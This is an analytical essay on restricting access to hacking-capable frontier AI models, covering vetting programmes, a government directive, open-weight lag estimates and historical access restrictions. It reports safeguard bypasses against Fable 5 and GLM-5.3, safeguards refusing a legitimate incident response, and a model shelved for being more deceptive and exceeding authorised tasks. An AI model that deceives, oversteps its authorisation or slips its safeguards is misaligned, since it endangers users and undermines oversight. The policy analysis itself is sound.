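On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later, it released Fable 5. The safeguards may have been nearly finished, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch. But the quick change shows how much a restriction depends on the developer's judgement of when its safeguards are good enough.

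Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos 5 and screened what people asked Fable 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation with Fable 5. If a request seems risky, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. At launch, the requests treated as risky included some about hacking, biology and chemistry, and any that looked like attempts at distillation.

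Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company decided which hacking requests to block. Anthropic blocked plainly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. It also blocked ambiguous ones, such as requests to find a flaw, which can be the first step in either repairing the flaw or exploiting it. As a safety margin, it blocked some requests that were probably harmless, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. With this margin, someone who tricks the classifiers slightly may get an answer that was never very dangerous.

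The public therefore got the model's general abilities 63 days after Glasswing began, but defenders kept their head start for as long as Fable's safeguards held and no comparable model without them was available. The safety margin made the head start more secure at the expense of legitimate security workers outside the programme, because Opus 4.8, rather than Fable, answered many of their questions. Anthropic later narrowed some of the blocks. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff consulted experts and retrained the biology classifier to allow more harmless work.

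OpenAI already had a similar programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber. It vetted security researchers and organisations, and gave approved defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, which they could use to look for flaws, study malicious software and work out how an attack had been carried out. The public version kept its normal restrictions.

The British defence research institute RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to vet experts and give them different levels of access. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* asks who sets the levels, on what published criteria, and what an applicant can do after a refusal. Each company had made its own rules, and some security researchers with access didn't understand exactly what they had received. Vetting also does little to stop attackers who use models on general sale. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that, in late 2025,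 used a commercial model and software it had built around the model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

Safeguards can block defenders while they are responding to an attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which distributes AI models for download, reported that hosted models had refused to help it respond to a security incident. It finished the work on an open-weight model. Investigating a break-in can involve handling the intruder's own code and commands, and a classifier may not be able to tell the investigator from the intruder. This is only one case, from a company whose business depends on open models, but it clearly shows the friction that Commey wanted developers to measure. An organisation can apply for vetted access, but it may not have time during an attack.

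By November Anthropic had turned its vetting into a regular application process. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2, the public version, and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model. Security teams apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a separate programme for the life sciences. Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for misuse, though some approved security customers can keep their existing exemptions for now. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

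The safeguards only slightly reduce Fable's performance outside the sensitive fields. On a test of scientific research using the command line, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. With its safeguards off, the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test, above Mythos 5.1's 61.7%. Anthropic has extended vetting beyond its best model, and security teams must now also apply for the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. As ordinary models improve, a developer that wants to keep an ability restricted has to restrict it in more of its products.

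### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Its vetted-access programmes checked organisations and their purposes, but a large American company could pass those checks and still employ many foreigners.

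Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

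The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, and the administration accused Anthropic of recklessness. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration code.

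The public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the order. If models that anyone could already use produced the same results, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little. The government may have had evidence it didn't publish.

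The legal basis was also doubtful. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that these rules fit hosted models badly, because a user's potential access to answers that don't exist yet does not count as a release of technology. The Commerce Department could in principle have listed the models as controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had cancelled the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

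On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to some US organisations, while the safer Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. This unexpected order makes sense if the government trusted checks on people more than checks on requests, because Anthropic knew who was using Mythos 5 but could not know this about the hundreds of millions of people to whom it had offered Fable 5.

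To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious attacks on its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

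Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to draft a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale has four criteria: how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could learn it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the June finding would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would help governments and companies avoid another recall over a minor bypass, but the companies writing it also benefit from low scores.

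### A voluntary order and the case that it amounts to licensing

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may then give the government early access. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, the government gets a model up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners do. A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14.

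The government therefore gets access before defenders do, and the wait can shorten their head start over adversaries. At the starting rate in Commey's model, sophisticated adversaries have about a 7% chance of finding a substitute within 30 days and about a 21% chance within 90. At the faster rate of 4 a year, the chances are 28% and 63%. Government experts might repair some important systems during the wait, but companies such as Mozilla couldn't start on their own code.

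The order is formally voluntary. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The Center also points out that a government test for dangerous models is what a mandatory system would need.

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview on 26 June. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) puts the number of customers at roughly 20 and describes them as approved by the administration. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The company thought its flagship version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, and didn't cross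 its risk threshold. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default".

The Commerce Department approved a wider launch after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, according to The Decoder. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, and reports that he called the government's technical abilities impressive. The delay may have improved the safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without a list of the changes.

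In October 2026 Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that although the order disclaims licensing, the government had forced one developer to withdraw its best models and got another to delay a release until officials agreed to it. A developer that saw both events would be unwise to launch a comparable model without asking first.

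Critics with very different politics had reached the same view. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto preapproval regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

The argument is convincing for June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is how an official would describe granting a licence. But an ordinary licensing system gives applicants published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal, and developers had none of these. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model. Anthropic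 wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent and fair process.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the framework shaped the models that came out that autumn.

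### People and countries without access

By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It also expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Most defenders therefore could not count on joining the programme before attackers had something similar.

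The small-town waterworks is a typical case. It could never meet a standard based on 100 million people, though the company that sells it control software might. It would not have needed Mythos for much routine work. Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report showed that generally available models could find the same simple flaws. Anthropic also offered qualifying security teams the software tools its partners had built. RUSI adds that focusing on frontier AI can distract from basic measures, such as proper passwords and protection against fraudulent emails. A small utility would probably gain more from those measures than from early access to a model it has no staff to use.

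Foreign defenders could lose access even after they had been admitted. The June expansion included organisations in Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Ten days later the directive barred all of them from Mythos 5. It did not affect Anthropic's other models, presumably including the older Mythos Preview, so these partners may have been able to continue some of their work. On 26 June the government allowed access to Mythos 5 again, but only for US organisations, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

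Anthropic had chosen partners in more than 15 countries outside the United States, so RUSI goes too far when it describes everyone outside the country as excluded. But RUSI is right that allies learned from the directive how little an invitation from an American company guaranteed. Days later, European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI executives at the G7 summit in France, without any firm result. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. RUSI doubts that such projects can bring real independence, and expects some countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

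Independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, also lack a settled right of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give them "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. EU law does give the EU's AI Office published powers to request information and evaluate models. RUSI contrasts these powers with the American order, where the threshold is classified and other governments can't see how officials apply it.

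### A model withheld for its own behaviour

In September OpenAI held back a model for a different reason. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

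Vetting customers would not have solved this problem. Anthropic could give Mythos to a bank because the danger came from what a criminal might ask it to do. If a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, a trustworthy bank is exposed too, possibly more than most customers, because it would connect the model to important systems. Giving defenders such a model first makes little sense until the developer has corrected it.

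OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about a month after the planned launch of the shelved version. By early December 2026 anyone could pay to use Astra or Fable 5.2, while the full hacking and biology abilities of Anthropic's best model remained available only to vetted organisations.

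## How far freely available models trail the best

Anthropic's vetting of Mythos users protects people only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Several research groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Their estimates range from about two to ten months, mainly because they use different tests and count from different dates.

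### How to compute a lag

Researchers can measure how far an open-weight model trails by counting the days between a closed model first reaching its score on the same tests and the release of its weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

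The lag between the same two models depends on which dates are used. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* on 23 October that Moonshot had begun selling hosted access to Kimi that day. Measured to that date, the lag is 52 days. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops suddenly, so figures from release days are lower than the average over a whole year.

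The method also cannot predict how long a lead will last. On 3 December, it could show that the best open-weight model was about as good as the best closed model of early September, but not how long Claude Fable 5.2, which then led the index with 368, would stay unmatched.

Raschka's release-day lags for other well-known open-weight models are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, trailed by about six months, while the Chinese model Kimi trailed by about three. The three-month lag therefore depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

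### What the measurements found

Epoch AI computes the lag for every day in a period and takes the average. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. These scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

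Epoch AI therefore recalculates the index many times from random samples of its data. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule produces the four-month average for early 2026. The average rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability directly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, and on longer simulated attacks on small networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the short tasks. On the 32-step attack, it got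 only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI agreed that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, but found its overall ability closer to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. By October, the best open-weight model for hacking was Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a very different test, in which models reason about how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs of it half-built.

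| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average for 2023–2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average for January–May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks and long attacks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
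| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, on one day | About 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

Researchers disagree about what counts as catching up. Raschka says DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 130 days. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran both models on different benchmarks and found R1 12 points short. On those benchmarks, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. R1 was probably close enough for many purposes in January, but users who needed o1-preview's full ability had to wait about twice as long.

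The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of tests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks with unpublished questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve a slightly worse version. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. But tuning to public tests could plausibly explain a difference this large, so the three- and four-month figures probably understate how far open-weight models trail. Everyday experience supports this. SemiAnalysis staff preferred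 Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose.

GLM-5.2's results at AISI also suggest that freely available models trail the best by more on long tasks than on short ones. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer simulated attacks. It also can't always tell whether a model stops because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

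How much less an open-weight model can do depends on both its lag in months and how fast the best models are improving. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, measured hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. It found open-weight models 5.7 months behind, and the length of task that the best models could handle had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. At the time, the best closed models could complete tasks that take an expert about three hours, so open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long.

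Lower prices partly make up for this. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. V4-Pro did much worse on the long attacks, so repeating them wouldn't always help. Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed on the short tasks, where V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5.

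The studies also disagree about the trend. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. These models needed eight and a half months in the era of reasoning models that began with o1, and about five in the current era of models that work as agents. The finding rests on only three eras, and on models and tests the analysts chose themselves. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, published in February 2026, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, put the gap at a steady six months and expected it to stay between six and nine. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had been growing since DeepSeek-R1.

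AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind closed models in hacking had narrowed. Those released in the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind, while GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were four to seven months behind. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched all came out before April 2026, when closed models' hacking ability jumped. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict how soon open-weight models would make the same jump.

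### How long Mythos Preview stayed unmatched

The jump came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. AISI says both brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Mythos Preview therefore had a hosted rival, with its own safeguards, after 16 days.

An open-weight rival took longer to appear. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In the meantime it gave access only to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done with Project Glasswing. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it came behind both on a test of writing exploits. On Z.ai's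 schedule, anyone could download the model 143 days, or slightly less than five months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Anthropic accepted that its partners' head start was over. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards.

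Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of an unguarded Chinese rival, but Lambert, who sympathizes with open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold. Barry's measurement is less definite. Counting back six to seven months from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, so GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview or only the models just before it.

Benchmark scores aren't precise enough to answer this question. noze's *GLM-5.3* cites Z.ai's own report that the model solved 105 of 869 exploit-writing tasks in the two hours allowed. It also describes a test in which models that reached the goal used the intended flaw only 36% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. In the other successful attempts, they found another way through, which would still serve an attacker but makes the scores harder to interpret.

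The match came early, even if it was only approximate. Anthropic had forecast six to 12 months, and Commey's starting assumption for sophisticated adversaries was just over a year on average. Anyone with suitable hardware waited less than five months. Most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched when the weights were released.

### The part of the gap that stays hidden

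Most published estimates of the lag compare only models that outsiders can use and test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI gives unreleased models as a reason its estimate may be too low. If outsiders can't test the world's best model, the measured lag leaves out the gap between that model and the best one on sale.

Mythos shows how large the omission can be. The dates below all measure the wait for the release of GLM-5.3's weights, assuming Z.ai kept to its two-week schedule.

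| Starting date in 2026 | Event | Days until 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public | 80 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 143 |
| Mid-February | Training of Mythos ends, on an assumption by Cloutier and colleagues | About 194 |

A vetted partner had the capability for almost five months before the public could download an equivalent, and Anthropic may have had it for more than six. A researcher who looked only at Anthropic's public models would report a lag of less than three months.

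Comparing open-weight models only with public models understates how far they trail the best, and this bias gets worse as developers restrict more. If every leading company stopped releasing new models but kept improving them internally, open-weight models would catch up with the last public models within months. The measured lag would fall to zero while the real lag grew. A shrinking measured lag is therefore poor evidence that restriction has failed, unless the researcher knows what the leading companies are holding back. Government testers can correct for some of this bias when they have access to restricted models, as AISI did with Mythos Preview.

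Companies rarely publish when they finish training a model, so the lag between internal use and public release is known for only a few models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate it at 218 days for GPT-4, about three weeks more than Thompson's figure, and at 114 days for Mythos, counting from the assumed end of training to the release of Fable 5. Neither figure is a reliable guide to an ordinary release, because the GPT-4 lag dates from 2022–2023 and Anthropic deliberately held Mythos back.

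If open-weight models trail the best public models by three to six months, and public models trail the leading companies' internal models by about four months, then people who rely on open-weight models are seven to ten months behind those companies' own staff. This estimate is rough, but it measures a company's advantage better than any comparison of public models does.

### Whether withholding a model slows its followers

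Lambert thinks followers probably keep up their steady pace in large part by constantly distilling the strongest closed models on sale. A company might therefore lengthen the lag by keeping its best model away from competitors. But Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepSeek-R1. A follower that trains this way needs good practice tasks and plenty of chips more than it needs a leader's answers.

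According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Hacking suits this kind of training because a program can check whether an exploit works. Lambert expected open-weight models to stay close to the best models in programming because public code is plentiful and a computer can also check the results.

Mythos provides a rough test of whether withholding a model keeps freely available ones further behind. Until 9 June, only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview. Fable 5, a guarded version whose classifiers also screened for distillation, was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July. Z.ai could therefore have had access to it for at most about seven weeks before announcing GLM-5.3. Yet the weights of GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Mythos Preview, within the four-to-seven-month lag that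 AISI had measured for closed models on general sale.

This suggests that withholding one model does little to slow followers, at least in hacking. But this is a single case, and Z.ai may have learned from GPT-5.5 and older Claude models, which were all on sale. The leading companies would probably all have to withhold their best models at once to deny followers good material to copy, but each would gain by selling its own while the others held back.

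Followers also copy ideas. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company finds a new way to train models and takes the lead, then others work out what it did and catch up. OpenAI's o1 began one such cycle, and Claude Opus 4.5, which was unusually reliable as an agent, began another. The leaders now release models so often (every 51 days on average between OpenAI and Anthropic) that followers soon see which approaches work. A company that used a new method only internally would give followers fewer hints.

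Money and chips have made less difference than many experts expected. In July 2026, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects called Kimi K3 a true frontier model built with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic has. Chinese laboratories may manage with less partly because they build openly on each other's published work. Lambert also suggests that extra computing power may bring ever smaller improvements.

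The trailing developers could lengthen the lag by no longer publishing weights. Z.ai took a small step in that direction with its two-week delay and vetted security partners, for the same reason Anthropic gave in April. If the next Chinese models are more dangerous, their developers or the Chinese government may decide to offer them only as hosted services. Attackers would then have to steal models or use those from slower open-weight developers such as Amazon.

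### Attacks built from published repairs

A lag of several months helps defenders only if they can repair their systems in that time, and the repairs can also help attackers. Anyone who compares the code before and after a fix can work out what the flaw was. Firefox is open-source, so its corrected code can become public before the update reaches users. Turning such a fix into an attack used to require scarce experts.

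In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could do much of the work of turning software patches into exploits on its own. It built working exploits for eight of 18 recent Firefox patches and eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows.

By the end of October an open-weight model could do something similar. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates had reached users. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two tests differed, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview at this work, but they do show that a costly skill became cheap and publicly available within months.

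A working exploit is only one part of a crime, and Lambert points out that an attacker using this one would still have to get people to visit a specially prepared website. In early October he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, because little had visibly changed after more than a month with GLM-5.3. Reports of serious flaws and hacks then multiplied. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repair.

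Two months without a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions about open-weight models. It is weaker evidence about ordinary crime, because victims may not discover or report a break-in for months, and nobody knows how many of the autumn's attacks involved an AI model.

The Firefox result means that defenders can have much less time to install a fix than the lag between models would suggest. An attacker who can build an exploit for $1,000 before users install the fix doesn't need to discover a new flaw. Software makers can reduce the danger by publishing the corrected code and the finished update at the same time, and by installing updates automatically.

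Programmes like Glasswing make this more urgent, because every flaw they repair in public code gives attackers another clue. People who install the extra repairs within days gain the most. A waterworks that updates its computers once a quarter could be in more danger for a while, because its old software would contain a growing number of publicly documented flaws.

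## Natural experiments on restricted and open access

Nobody knows whether Z.ai would have matched Claude Mythos Preview sooner if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April. A case history shows what happened under one access rule, but estimating the rule's effect also requires knowing what would have happened under another. Comparing restricted models with freely released ones doesn't solve this problem, because developers tend to restrict their most powerful models, which would attract the most interest from rivals anyway.

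In a natural experiment, similar things or people end up under different access rules for reasons unrelated to how promising they are. Researchers can then use the less restricted group to estimate what would have happened to the more restricted group under looser rules.

Researchers often estimate the effect of a restriction with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that programmers in a country that blocks an AI service finish 100 tasks in the week before the block and 92 in the week after. In a neighbouring country without a block, the number falls from 100 to 97. The block accounts for five of the eight lost tasks if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

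Frontier models are too new for anyone to have studied the effects of a restriction over many years, so the best long-run evidence comes from other things researchers build on, such as genes, laboratory mice and inventions.

### Genes that a company sequenced first

Around 2000, two groups were racing to sequence the human genome, or read the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The Human Genome Project, a public effort, had to post its results online within 24 hours. The company Celera published a draft in 2001 but kept control of the genes that only it had sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost control of each gene when the public project sequenced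 it too, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced them all.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared about 1,700 Celera genes with genes that the public project had sequenced in the same year. From 2001 to 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each public gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones.

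Part of that gap arose because the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. The public project had deliberately sequenced some genes of known medical importance early, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease. To isolate the effect of access, Williams also followed each Celera gene over time. Research on a gene increased in the first year after it became free and stayed higher, so scientists were not just publishing papers they had held back.

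In a third test, Williams compared Celera genes only with each other. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which it was sequenced. The genes that became free in 2003 soon attracted about as many new papers a year as the others. But scientists still knew less about them for the rest of the decade, although the difference was statistically clear only in some years. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of about a year of research for each extra year of restriction. Overall, Williams estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

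A restriction can discourage work even when the owner is willing to sell access. In theory, a company with a good idea for a diagnostic test could have bought a licence, and both sides would have profited. But companies often negotiate a licence only after they have paid for the research, when their bargaining position is weak. In the chemical and drug industries, companies agree only 23% of licences beforehand.

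The study's main weakness is that it compares genes with one another. If scientists avoided Celera's genes and worked on free ones instead, total research fell by less than the estimated 20% to 30%. Celera may also have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, because the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003 after the company entered the race. Williams therefore doesn't conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera.

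### Engineered mice

In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that limited the restrictions on academic use of certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared later research that used these mice with research that used mice the agreements did not cover.

Research using the mice increased after they were freed from DuPont's restrictions. Murray and colleagues attribute the increase largely to scientists exploring more varied lines of research, and new researchers also entered the field. Williams cites an earlier analysis by Murray's team, which found that citations to papers on these mice rose by 20% to 40% relative to papers on other mice. This is close in size to the effect of Celera's restrictions.

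Looser terms did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This counts against the argument companies often make for restrictions, that nobody would pay to invent something others could freely use. But it is only weak evidence about AI, because a new strain of mouse costs far less to develop than a frontier model.

The comparison also assumes that research on both groups of mice would have followed the same trend without the agreements. If the affected mice suited a field that was becoming popular, some of the increase would have happened anyway. Citations are also a better measure of academic research than of products.

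### Secret inventions in the Second World War

Celera and DuPont restricted the use of things that were already publicly known. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office went further and ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 inventions, ranging from radar to synthetic materials. Inventors who disclosed one risked up to two years in prison, and they had no right of appeal. The government cancelled most of the orders together, effective 30 November 1945.

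Officials chose important inventions for secrecy, so Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, could not simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. But the secrecy orders all ended on the same date, so inventions from early in the war stayed secret for longer than later ones. The Patent Office took about two and a half years longer to grant a secret patent from 1940 or 1941 than an ordinary patent from the same year and field. For patents from 1945, there was almost no difference.

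Longer secrecy led to less later work. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been kept secret for longer, after Gross adjusted for differences between years and fields. Gross found no such effect for government contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with trustworthy suppliers, which may have reduced the damage. AI developers now share restricted models with vetted partners in a similar way.

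The gap appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years later, then faded. Gross therefore thinks that secrecy led to a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions but did not make people forget the originals. The effects on firms lasted longer. Small firms with a large share of secret inventions in a field were still less likely to patent in that field in the late 1950s.

Some firms may have kept inventing without seeking patents, and patent records can't rule this out. The data also miss some of the earliest follow-on work, because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947.

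Gross also tested whether the secrecy worked by tracing technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents. Before 1945, these words were no more common in other patents and in books than new words from ordinary patents. From 1945, they suddenly became more common. This suggests that the orders kept the inventions out of public view. The test covers only published text, so it can't show whether foreign spies had learned of the inventions.

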